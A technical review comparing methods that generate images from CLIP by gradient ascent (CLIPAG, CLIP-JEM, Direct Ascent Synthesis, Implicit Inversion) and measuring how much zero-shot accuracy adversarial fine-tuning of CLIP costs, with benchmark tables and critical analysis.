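T2I-CompBench tests whether a picture gets the details of a prompt right, such as which object is red and which is to the left. Ganz and Elad made ten pictures per prompt and compared the results with published scores. Attend-and-Excite adjusts Stable Diffusion 2 during generation to keep it from leaving out objects in the prompt.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 2 | Attend-and-Excite | CLIP-JEM, XXL |
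|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.507 | 0.640 | 0.567 |
| Shape | 0.422 | 0.452 | 0.502 |
| Texture | 0.492 | 0.596 | 0.613 |
| Spatial relations | 0.134 | 0.146 | 0.084 |
| Other relations | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Complex prompts | 0.339 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| **Average** | **0.368** | **0.414** | **0.400** |

CLIP-JEM's advantage over Stable Diffusion 2 comes almost entirely from colour, shape and texture. CLIP-JEM does worse than Stable Diffusion 2 on complex prompts and much worse on spatial relations, where even the diffusion models do poorly. Ganz and Elad blame CLIP, which is known to have trouble telling "a cup on a book" from "a book on a cup". If both arrangements get nearly the same score, gradient ascent can't reliably put the cup in the right place.

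Its small lead on other relations, such as one person speaking to another, means little because a CLIP model scored them. The scores for colour, shape and texture are better evidence because they come from a model that answers questions about the picture. Model size barely changed the average, which was 0.398 for ConvNeXt-Base and 0.400 for XXL. Ganz and Elad credit the combination of the two losses, but they didn't run CLIPAG on this benchmark, so the strength on attributes could come from adversarial training alone.

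### Steering other image programs

CLIP-JEM's gradients can also guide a diffusion model that has never seen text. Ganz and Elad used one trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. At each of 25 steps, the diffusion model estimates the finished picture $\hat x_0$, and CLIP-JEM moves the estimate towards the prompt:

$$\hat x_0\leftarrow\hat x_0+s\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\cos(f(\hat x_0),g(t))$$

The diffusion model then continues from the altered estimate. With the same random start, the guided pictures matched the prompt, while the unguided ones showed something unrelated. These are selected examples without scores, and much of their realism comes from the diffusion model, but they show that a single gradient, without augmentation, contains usable information about the text.

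In CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP, CLIP-JEM without augmentation produced pictures that looked about as good as those from original CLIP with augmentation. CLIP-JEM may also be more reliable than original CLIP for scoring images. Under the 2/255 attack that inflated original CLIP's score for noise, CLIP-JEM still scored well-edited photographs about twice as high as the noise. Ganz and Elad report no zero-shot classification accuracy for CLIP-JEM.

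### The same combination in classifiers

Later work has combined adversarial and energy training mainly in classifiers with a fixed list of classes, where the effect on FID can be even larger. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) further trained adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with two losses. One is the ordinary adversarial training loss, and the other teaches the network to tell real ImageNet photographs from images made by gradient ascent towards a class. Robust accuracy in the table is for attacks with an L2 budget of 3.0.

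| Classifier | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Both losses | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 71.3% | 45.9% | 37.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Both losses | 58.8% | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Adversarial only | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | Both losses | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 |

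The best FID, 3.3, is better than that of some well-known diffusion models on this benchmark, including one that scored 3.6. But clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points for ConvNeXt and by up to 12.5 for the others. Using more ascent steps for the negatives improved the images and reduced accuracy further. The energy loss probably contributed little to ConvNeXt's large gain in robust accuracy, because the model's first round of training used an L∞ budget and the second used an L2 budget, which is also the kind used in the test.

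Yin and colleagues start from real photographs rather than noise, using Open Images photographs that show none of the ImageNet classes. For the ConvNeXt with adversarial training only, a search over the number of gradient steps found that zero was best, because following the model's gradients made the FID worse. Its FID of 44.5 is therefore the score of the unaltered photographs. With both losses, 36 steps lowered the FID to 3.3.

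Adversarial training also seems to keep energy training stable. When Yin and colleagues combined the energy loss with ordinary classification on a ResNet-50, the gradients of the class scores grew by orders of magnitude, but with adversarial training they stayed bounded. Small gradients keep the energy from diverging. This is consistent with Ganz and Elad's finding that CLIP-JEM's energy loss failed when used alone.

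An experiment on CIFAR-10 casts some doubt on the idea that generated negatives account for most of the improvement in realism. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added two energy losses to adversarial training, one after the other. The first narrows the gap in energy between a photograph and its attacked version, and improved the FID from 173.5 to 42.6. The second, which uses generated negatives, improved it only to 39.7. The adversarial-only run collapsed partway through training, which may exaggerate the first gain. Still, attacked photographs can evidently serve in part as negatives. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) had already explained the generative ability of adversarially trained models in this way, by treating adversarial training as a biased form of energy training.

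In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 JEMs that differed only in the weight of the energy objective, and found that an intermediate weight matched human perception best on all six of their tests. In one test, people had clicked on the parts of a photograph that helped them recognize the object. Maps of what influenced the model matched those clicks best at a weight of 0.3. With no energy training the maps were fragmented, and with too much they lost their focus on the object. For ImageNet, however, the models worked on the compressed output of a pretrained autoencoder, so these results don't directly concern pixel gradients.

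### Is CLIP-JEM still generator-free?

CLIP-JEM still counts as generator-free, because no other network outputs an image during or after training. It also relies on fewer outside components than CLIPAG, since it doesn't use a Gaussian mixture.

But CLIP-JEM was trained to generate images. Its training resembles that of a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones, except that CLIP-JEM's pictures are made by gradient ascent on the second network. Ganz and Elad describe the result as a generative model built from CLIP. CLIP-JEM's training corrected its pictures directly, so only CLIPAG's show what an encoder can produce after learning just to match texts and resist attacks. In the controlled comparison, the relevant figure for what robustness alone contributes is 82.0, not 26.7.

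FID can also depend heavily on the starting image. Jiang and colleagues generated images with WEAT, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and compared two ways of starting the synthesis. The same network got an FID of 30.7 with one and 177.9 with the other. In Yin and colleagues' system, real photographs supply textures, lighting and much of the variety. Their theory predicts that an ideal model would give all real images the same energy. The energy would then not distinguish common scenes from rare ones, and the mix of pictures would depend on where the ascent begins.

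CLIP-JEM starts from noise instead, and Ganz and Elad acknowledge that its images for the same prompt look much alike. They kept the noise low during synthesis for stability, and suggest that more noise or different starting images could make the results more varied.

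## Can an encoder without adversarial training do the same?

CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM retrain CLIP's image encoder before generating images. Three other methods keep CLIP's original weights and change how they search for an image. All three produce recognizable images from a prompt, so adversarial training isn't strictly necessary. However, their FID is much worse than CLIPAG's, and each needs extra techniques to handle the original CLIP's noisy gradients.

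### Optimizing pixels with penalties

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, made pictures from prompts to find out what CLIP had learned from OpenAI's unpublished training data. With the signs written out, they search for the picture $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\;\cos(f(A(x)),g(t))-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\,\|x\|_1$$

Here $A$ is a random change to the picture, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of two penalties. Total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 224 pixels that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a total variation of 44.6, while a smooth ramp from 0.4 to 0.6 has 0.2, so this term mainly penalises static. The last term is the sum of the absolute colour values, which discourages extreme ones.

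At every step, the program makes a batch of copies of the picture and changes each one differently. It rotates them by up to 30 degrees, shifts them by up to a tenth of their width, rescales and recolours them, and adds noise to about half. The picture starts as noise, 64 pixels on a side, and grows to 128 pixels after 900 steps and 224 after 1,800. The run ends after 3,400 steps. At the smallest size, the picture has only 12,288 colour values, about a twelfth of the final number, so much of the layout can form before the program can adjust the finest detail.

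The results include recognizable pictures of actors and of a panda mixing chemicals in a laboratory. Their quality seems to depend on CLIP's original training. Kazemi and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 versions of CLIP. The two trained on 12 million and 15 million image–caption pairs produced much worse pictures than OpenAI's, which was trained on 400 million. The datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause.

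### What the pictures reveal about CLIP

Some of the pictures show mistakes. For example, the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which suggests that CLIP treats a sentence partly as an unordered collection of words. CLIP-JEM's poor results on spatial relations also suggest this.

Other pictures show social biases. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 pictures for the prompt "A successful student in university" and used a different CLIP model to label each person as a man or a woman. It labelled 98 as men. It labelled all 100 as women for each of nurse, kindergarten teacher and midwife, and 99 as men for each of firefighter and construction worker. The labelling model may share these biases, but its labels weren't based only on the occupation, since they matched the gender more than 99% of the time when the prompt specified it.

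The method also produced sexual imagery from harmless prompts. An automatic safety checker flagged between 7 and 22 of 100 pictures for each of four male actors, but 94 of 100 for one actress. Her count fell to 43 with a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B instead of OpenAI's data. Kazemi and colleagues take the high counts as a sign that OpenAI's training data contained a lot of sexual material.

These counts probably exaggerate how biased CLIP is in ordinary use. Gradient ascent maximises the score, so even a slight preference for male students could make nearly every run produce a man. The same preference might only slightly change how CLIP ranks real photographs of students. Kazemi and colleagues warn that behaviour seen in generated pictures may not appear in CLIP's other uses.

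The pictures also seem to contain more than people see in them. In three runs, the checker flagged pictures generated from the prompt "A beautiful landscape". Kazemi and colleagues searched a list of 11,913 words and found that those closest to the prompt's embedding were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", while those closest to the finished picture's embedding were mostly obscenities and insults. A picture can evidently match its prompt very closely and also match unrelated words, much as an adversarial example can.

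### A picture as a stack of layers

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use no penalties. They write the picture $I$ as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture (1 by 1) to full size (224 by 224):

$$I=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\left(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

Each layer $P_r$ holds $r$ by $r$ pixels in three colours. The program enlarges the layers to 224 by 224 pixels and adds them up, and the tanh function keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then adjusts all the layers at once.

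Fort and Whitaker run 100 steps of plain gradient ascent. Each step uses 32 copies of the picture, shifted at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. Three ViT-B/32 CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP, score the copies, and the program averages their gradients. Each picture therefore takes $100\times32\times3=9{,}600$ forward and backward passes.

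The layers don't rule out any picture, because the full-size layer could produce all of them by itself. Instead, they change which features grow fastest. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the sum of the layers, and let the matrix $U_r$ enlarge layer $r$ to full size. By the chain rule, the gradient for that layer is $U_r^\top g$. After a step of size $\alpha$ in every layer, the sum changes by

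$$\alpha\sum_r U_rU_r^\top g$$

Suppose there are only two layers, 224 and 112 pixels wide, and each value in the smaller one fills a 2 by 2 block of pixels when enlarged. The gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients for its four pixels. If all four are +1, the value rises by $4\alpha$, which raises each pixel by $4\alpha$. The full-size layer adds another $\alpha$, for a total of $5\alpha$ per pixel. If the four gradients are +1, −1, −1 and +1, they cancel in the smaller layer, and each pixel moves by only $\alpha$.

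More layers make the difference much larger. With widths of 224, 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, a change that is uniform over a 32 by 32 block grows $1+4+16+64+256+1{,}024=1{,}365$ times as fast as fine static with an equally strong gradient. To dominate after 100 steps, static would have to raise the score far more steeply than coarse shapes do, though it might return in a much longer run. This calculation covers only a simplified version of the method, and Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why it works.

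The paper tests the parts of its method by making pictures in three ways. Optimizing the pixels directly gave the usual static. Adding the altered copies and the three models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the layers as well gave a coherent picture. This is a single set of examples without scores, but it supports the paper's claim that neither the layers nor the altered copies are enough alone.

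Fort and Whitaker also looked at the picture's power spectrum, which shows how much of its variation is coarse and how much is fine. In natural photographs, the power at spatial frequency $f$ (the number of cycles across the picture) falls roughly as $1/f^2$, while static has equal power at all frequencies. The generated picture followed the $1/f^2$ pattern, which they took as evidence that the layers guide the search towards natural images.

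The layers could produce that pattern by themselves, however. A layer $r$ pixels wide can hold up to $r/2$ cycles, and it multiplies the size of the step by about $(224/r)^2$. If the stack contains every width from 1 to 224, the total factor for a fairly low frequency $f$ is

$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2\approx\frac{224^2}{2f}$$

This is proportional to $1/f$, and power is the square of amplitude, so the first step would have a power spectrum of about $1/f^2$ even if the gradient were white noise. A natural spectrum also contains no information about where things are in the picture, so a meaningless texture can have one too.

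The method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, but the combined score it maximizes is probably much more robust than any of the three encoders. Averaging gradients over noisy copies is a form of randomized smoothing. Noise of standard deviation 0.2 has an L2 length of about 78 on a picture of this size, some 52 times the perturbation limit used in CLIPAG's training. The random shifts also move the picture relative to the transformer's grid of patches, which should help to remove the grid from the gradient. Using three CLIP models helps too, because a pattern that fools one may not fool the other two.

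Fort and Whitaker also rebuilt pictures from their embeddings alone, recovering the main objects, colours and style from as few as 512 numbers per encoder. In a similar test in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, pixel optimization on original CLIP produced only noise. Original CLIP's embedding evidently contains this information, but unrestricted gradient ascent doesn't turn it into a picture.

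The method still needs extra prompts to get larger features right. To keep the words of the prompt from appearing in the picture, Fort and Whitaker subtract 0.3 times the similarity to the text "Optical Character Recognition". They add or subtract other prompts to improve the lighting and to avoid several overlapping scenes. They also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at making pictures, for no obvious reason.

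### A small network that draws the picture

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of a small drawing network instead of pixels or layers of pixels. The network takes a position in the picture and outputs the colour there, so running it at every position gives the whole picture. It has five hidden layers of 256 units and more than 260,000 weights, which exceeds the number of colour values in the picture. The network applies sine functions to its inputs, and its initial settings make the early layers control mostly coarse features and the later layers fine ones.

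To make a picture from a prompt, the program works as follows:

1. Search a collection of captioned images, LAION Aesthetics, for the caption closest to the prompt.
2. Blur that caption's image heavily and train the drawing network to reproduce the blurred version.
3. Correct the prompt's embedding so that it lies closer to where image embeddings are.
4. Draw the picture, make 32 altered copies, and average their embeddings from an unmodified ViT-B/32.
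5. Adjust the drawing network so that this average moves towards the corrected prompt, and also towards a blend of the embeddings of eight similar real images.
6. Repeat the last two steps 400 times, with the highest learning rate moving from coarse layers to finer ones.

D’Orazio and colleagues call the second step "adversarially robust initialization", which is easy to misread. If $d_\phi$ is the drawing network with weights $\phi$, the training solves

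$$\min_\phi\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le0.01\|\phi\|}\;L\big(d_{\phi+\Delta},\,\mathrm{blur}(x)\big)$$

The training keeps the drawing network's output close to the blurred image $x$ even when the attack changes the network's weights by up to 1% of their norm. This prevents the first few updates from destroying the starting image. CLIP is not involved in this step and remains as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as before.

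The third step addresses the modality gap between CLIP's text and image embeddings. The program takes the 256 captions closest to the prompt and puts their embeddings into a matrix $E_T$, with the embeddings of their images in $E_I$. It then finds the rotation $R$ (possibly with a reflection) that best carries the captions onto their images:

$$\min_R\|RE_T-E_I\|_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I$$

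The new target is $R\,g(t)$. A rotation preserves the angles between text embeddings, so two prompts with similar meanings would remain close under the same $R$. The 256 pairs can only partly determine a rotation in 512 dimensions. But the prompt resembles the captions in these pairs, so most of its embedding probably lies in the part of the space where they do determine the rotation.

D’Orazio and colleagues tested the components on 1,000 captions from MS-COCO. CLIPSIM here is 100 times the cosine similarity.

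| Version | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 | 7.7 |
| No coarse-to-fine schedule | 185.1 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| No attack on the drawing network's weights | 121.0 | 43.0 | 7.3 |
| No schedule and no embedding correction | 111.3 | 46.4 | 9.1 |
| No schedule and no blend of real images | 119.7 | 49.5 | 7.9 |

The coarse-to-fine schedule seems to matter most. Without it, stripes appeared almost immediately and never went away. But the last two rows are also labeled as lacking the schedule, and their FID is far better than 185.1. If those labels are correct, removing the embedding correction from a version without the schedule improves the FID by 74 points, and the components interact in a way that nobody has explained. The labels may be wrong, though, because D'Orazio and colleagues discuss these rows as though only the correction or only the blend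 were missing.

In three of the four reduced versions, CLIPSIM rises while FID gets worse. D'Orazio and colleagues saw duplicated objects and harsher colours in the versions without the correction or the blend. These components seem to work by keeping the picture from matching its prompt too closely.

To test how much the program copies from the real images, D'Orazio and colleagues started from images that didn't match the prompt, such as a lake when the prompt described oranges in a bowl. The finished pictures still showed what the prompt described, but the starting image influenced their arrangement and, more strongly, their colours. Starting from a neon-lit city worked less well and left visible flaws.

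They also tested a "plain" version that starts from random weights and uses neither the embedding correction nor the blend of real images. This makes it the better test of what the original CLIP can do without retrieved images. Its FID on 10,000 MS-COCO captions was 92.7, compared with 72.5 for the full method. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the plain version scored 119.2 and the full method 86.4.

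The 2025 preprint, *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder*, described the method as working without "any decoder, training, or fine-tuning". The 2026 version says only that the method needs no pretrained decoder and no changes to CLIP. That is more accurate, because the method trains a network to draw each picture.

### How the methods compare

D'Orazio and colleagues compared their method with the others on MS-COCO captions. The table also lists the plain version of their method and the number of images used to compute each score.

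| Method | CLIP's weights | Image encoder | Pictures | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | Fine-tuned | ViT-B/32 | 30,000 | 42.3 | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| CLIP-JEM | Fine-tuned | ViT-B/32 | 30,000 | 68.3 | 34.5 | – |
| CLIP-JEM | Fine-tuned | ConvNeXt-XXL | 30,000 | 23.4 | 33.5 | – |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Original | ViT | 10,000 | 140.1 | 61.4 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis | Original | One ViT-B/32 | 10,000 | 161.8 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
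| Direct Ascent Synthesis | Original | Three ViT-B/32 | 10,000 | 121.6 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| Implicit Inversion, plain | Original | ViT-B/32 | 10,000 | 92.7 | 46.9 | 9.5 |
| Implicit Inversion, full | Original | ViT-B/32 | 10,000 | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. FID tends to be higher with fewer images, which probably explains why Implicit Inversion scored 107.1 on 1,000 captions and 72.5 on 10,000. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 should matter much less, so it is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between Implicit Inversion and CLIPAG. The best CLIP-JEM encoder is nearly ten times as large as a ViT-B/32 image encoder, and its score of 23.4 reflects the energy loss as well as robustness.

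The MS-COCO result for Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model looks suspicious. Its CLIPSIM of 22.7 is close to the score for white noise, although the method is designed to raise CLIP similarity. The same version reached 38.1 on Flickr30k. The MS-COCO run may have gone wrong, or some CLIP models may work poorly with the method. Using three models improved the FID by 40 points here, whereas Fort and Whitaker had found that it improved their pictures only marginally.

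Kazemi and colleagues' method has by far the highest CLIPSIM and one of the worst FIDs. Its similarity of 0.614 is just above the 0.6 that Salvatore and colleagues reached with pictures of pure static. People can recognize the method's pictures, but much of the score may come from patterns that people don't notice.

The closest comparison between a fine-tuned and an original encoder is CLIP-JEM on ViT-B/32 against the full version of Implicit Inversion. Both start from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and their FIDs are similar, at 68.3 and 72.5. But CLIP-JEM generates images from uniform noise in 50 gradient steps on a single view, while Implicit Inversion uses retrieved images and 400 steps with 32 copies per step, or 12,800 passes through the encoder. CLIP-JEM's faster generation first requires a long, compute-intensive training run.

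### Does robustness add knowledge or a prior?

These results could mean that adversarial training gives CLIP's encoder new information about how objects look. They could also mean that the encoder already contained this information and the training adds a prior, a built-in preference for some pictures over others. In the second case, hand-built constraints such as layers, penalties and altered copies of the image could replace at least part of the training.

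The pictures made with original CLIP favour the second reading. Direct Ascent Synthesis and the plain version of Implicit Inversion use no retrieved images, and their constraints contain no information about what a volcano or a castle looks like, so that information must come from CLIP's original weights. FARE supports the same conclusion. Its fine-tuning uses no text and aims only to reproduce the original embeddings, so it cannot teach the encoder which shapes belong to which words, yet FARE encoders can still be used to make recognizable pictures from text.

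Direct Ascent Synthesis also shares CLIPAG's flaw of tending to write words from the prompt into its pictures. This happens because the stack of layers suppresses only fine-grained changes, and lettering is coarser than that.

But adversarial training does more than make gradient ascent easier. In tests by Croce and colleagues, it also brought CLIP closer to people's judgements of image similarity. On the NIGHTS dataset, the original ViT-B/32 agreed with people 85.1% of the time, the FARE version 91.1% and the TeCoA version 91.0%. This test doesn't involve generating images, so easier optimization can't explain the gain. The encoder seems to have learned during fine-tuning which differences between images to ignore, which is knowledge about images in general rather than particular objects.

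Hand-built constraints also haven't matched robustness yet. CLIPAG's FID of 42.3 is about half that of plain Implicit Inversion. Even without altered copies, the CLIPAG encoder that Ganz and Elad retrained on ConvNeXt-Large scored 82.0, although it is a larger network. The existing constraints may be too crude, since they favour coarse shapes over fine ones everywhere. A robust encoder can keep the fine details that matter, such as an eye, and discard static of the same size.

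If robustness supplied only a prior, its advantage should shrink as the other constraints improve. Ganz and Elad's CLIPDraw experiment gives mixed evidence on this. Adding altered copies nearly eliminated CLIPAG's lead in retrieval precision according to one judge, but not according to the other.

Implicit Inversion is a better test because its constraints are much stronger. D'Orazio and colleagues have run it with CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM in place of the original CLIP, but they show only a few example pictures. Scoring each version on the same 10,000 captions would show how much a robust encoder still adds. For a fair comparison, the original encoder would need the same architecture and starting weights as the robust one.

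## How much zero-shot accuracy does robustness cost?

Adversarial fine-tuning usually makes CLIP less accurate on unaltered images. In the most careful comparison of TeCoA and FARE, accuracy falls by 6 to 19 percentage points on datasets not used in the fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding figure for CLIPAG, so we can only use encoders trained for robustness to estimate how much accuracy CLIP loses when its gradients become recognizable.

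### TeCoA and FARE on the same encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues tested five versions of ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, ranging from car models to satellite images. They measured clean accuracy on all the test pictures and robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures per dataset, using two strong attacks of 100 steps each. Numbers in brackets are percentage-point changes from the original CLIP.

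| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 datasets, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA2 | 80.2% (+5.3) | 60.0% (−13.1) | 62.3% | 43.6% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE2 | 74.2% (−0.7) | 67.0% (−6.1) | 46.1% | 43.1% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA4 | 75.2% (+0.3) | 54.2% (−18.9) | 60.6% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
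| FARE4 | 70.4% (−4.5) | 61.1% (−12.0) | 52.4% | 45.9% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

On the 13 datasets, FARE2 and TeCoA2 are about equally robust at 2/255, but FARE2 loses less than half as much clean accuracy. Training with twice the perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by about six more points for both methods. It also raises robust accuracy at 4/255 by 12 points for FARE but only five for TeCoA, which becomes slightly less robust at 2/255.

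EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accounts for nearly half of FARE2's average loss in accuracy. Accuracy on it falls from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 25.4% with FARE2. On the other twelve datasets, FARE2 loses an average of 3.3 points and TeCoA2 loses 11.0.

The other is PCAM, a two-class set of tissue scans. Original CLIP gets 52.0% there, barely better than guessing. FARE4 gets 50.0% on clean scans and 50.2% under both attacks, which is what an encoder would score if it gave nearly every scan the same answer. An attack can't lower such an encoder's score, so it looks robust on PCAM even though it can't tell the two classes apart. Without PCAM, FARE4 and TeCoA4 are tied at 31% under the 4/255 attack.

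### Why TeCoA does best on ImageNet

TeCoA was trained with ImageNet's class names, so ImageNet isn't a zero-shot test for it. This training teaches the encoder to classify ImageNet images as well as making it robust, and TeCoA2 is 5.3 points more accurate than the original CLIP on clean photographs. FARE is trained to reproduce the original CLIP's embeddings, including those that lead to wrong answers, so it has no comparable way to improve.

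The same training lowers TeCoA's accuracy on other datasets because it teaches the encoder only to distinguish ImageNet's classes. TeCoA2 loses 27.8 points on Stanford Cars, which tests telling car models apart, and 27.4 on a dataset of flower species. FARE2 loses 7.4 and 8.6 points on the same two datasets. TeCoA2 loses only 3.2 points on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as "cat" and "truck".

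Training on class names can't be the whole explanation, because FARE uses no text and still loses accuracy. Wang and colleagues, who trained the robust encoder ΔCLIP from scratch, tested several models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. The original CLIP scored 70.8%, FARE2 40.6% and TeCoA2 32.5%. ImageNet-A's class names all come from ImageNet, so the difficulty must come from the photographs. This fits with Wang and colleagues' view that the robust models may have overfitted to ImageNet, which they suspect but don't establish. They also note that OpenAI's CLIP does unusually well on ImageNet-A. An OpenCLIP model of the same size, without any adversarial training, scored only 46.5%, so the large drop may be partly due to the original CLIP's high starting accuracy.

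### Does embedding drift predict the loss?

FARE is designed on the assumption that embedding drift lowers accuracy. As a rough check, the table lists Schlarmann and colleagues' squared embedding distances for ViT-L/14, measured on ImageNet, alongside the accuracies on the 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | Distance, clean | Clean accuracy lost | Distance, attacked | Increase under attack | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
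|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE2 | 32.7 | 6.1 points | 103.9 | 71.2 | 20.5% |
| FARE4 | 47.6 | 12.0 points | 81.9 | 34.3 | 32.4% |
| TeCoA2 | 236.9 | 13.1 points | 301.9 | 65.0 | 27.0% |
| TeCoA4 | 292.7 | 18.9 points | 335.0 | 42.3 | 31.9% |

Encoders that drift further lose more clean accuracy, but the loss isn't proportional to the drift. TeCoA2 has five times the squared distance of FARE4 but loses only about one point more. Part of TeCoA's drift is a change in embedding length, which doesn't affect zero-shot classification.

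Distance from the original embeddings under attack is a poor guide to robustness. FARE2 stays much closer to the original embeddings than TeCoA4 does, but its robust accuracy is 11 points lower. The increase in distance that the attack causes is a better guide, since the encoders with the smallest increases have the highest robust accuracy. An encoder can evidently be robust even if its embeddings have moved away from the original ones. With only four encoders, this is only a pattern worth testing.

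### How the loss grows with the budget

Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 with TeCoA, FARE and their own method, TRAG, at four perturbation budgets, and attacked each encoder at the budget used to train it. They report accuracy averaged over 16 datasets, including ImageNet. The original CLIP's average clean accuracy is 65.6%.

| Budget | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | FARE, clean | FARE, robust | TRAG, clean | TRAG, robust |
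|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3% | 38.4% | 61.9% | 38.7% | 63.7% | 44.4% |
| 2/255 | 49.2% | 26.3% | 57.1% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| 3/255 | 42.9% | 18.9% | 52.5% | 22.8% | 56.4% | 28.1% |
| 4/255 | 37.5% | 14.0% | 47.7% | 17.9% | 54.6% | 22.2% |

FARE's clean accuracy falls almost linearly as the attack budget used in training grows, with losses of 3.7, 8.5, 13.1 and 17.9 points. Extrapolating to zero budget gives a loss of about zero, as expected, because FARE has nothing to learn without an attack. TeCoA loses 9.3, 16.4, 22.7 and 28.1 points, and the same extrapolation gives a loss of two or three points at zero budget. This suggests that training on ImageNet's class names does some damage even without attacks, though nobody has trained such an encoder to confirm it.

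Schlarmann and colleagues' own FARE ViT-B/32 encoders lost similar amounts on a different selection of datasets, 3.6 points at 1/255 and 15.5 at 4/255. Larger encoders seem to lose less, since the group's ViT-L/14 lost 12.0 points at 4/255.

### Newer fine-tuning methods

Cui and colleagues measured an average loss of 6.0 points for TRAG at 2/255, compared with 8.5 for FARE. Including ImageNet improves TRAG's average, because TRAG trains on ImageNet's labels, as TeCoA does, and its accuracy there rises from 61.9% to 71.2%. On the other 15 datasets, TRAG loses an average of 7.0 points, still less than FARE's 8.7, and its lead in robust accuracy over the strongest earlier method shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0. On ViT-L/14, again at 2/255 and with ImageNet included, TRAG reached 70.8% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy, compared with 69.1% and 45.0% for FARE.

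QT-AFT, which adds detailed captions to FARE's loss, comes with its own protocol. Waseda and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 at 4/255 and tested it on 16 datasets, not counting ImageNet, using the AutoAttack suite at the same budget:

| Encoder | Clean | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% |

These figures omit the original CLIP, so they rank the methods without showing how much accuracy each one loses. Cui and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 at 2/255 and found the opposite order for clean accuracy, with QT-AFT one point below FARE. A difference of about a point between methods may not hold with a different encoder, budget or set of datasets.

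PCAM also changes one of Waseda and colleagues' conclusions. Over 12 datasets on ViT-L/14, they found QT-AFT more accurate than FARE on clean images (57.2% against 54.5%) but slightly less robust (24.7% against 25.5%). FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM with and without an attack, which again suggests that it gave every scan the same answer. Without PCAM, QT-AFT also has the higher robust accuracy, at 24.3% against 23.5%.

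Other methods from 2026 improve on FARE mainly in robustness rather than in accuracy on clean pictures. With training on Tiny-ImageNet and attacks of 1/255, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports robust accuracy 17.5 points above FARE's, but FARE had the highest clean accuracy. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports clean accuracy slightly below FARE's and attributes this to the captions in its training. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) is an exception, reporting better results than earlier methods on both clean and attacked pictures.

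### Adversarial training from the start

ΔCLIP comes closest to robustness without a loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and with TeCoA and FARE encoders derived from that model. The attacks had a budget of 4/255. The averages below are for nine of their datasets, including cars, flowers, pets and EuroSAT. The original CLIP in this table is the version that takes 336-pixel images, as ΔCLIP does.

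| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| FARE4, ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

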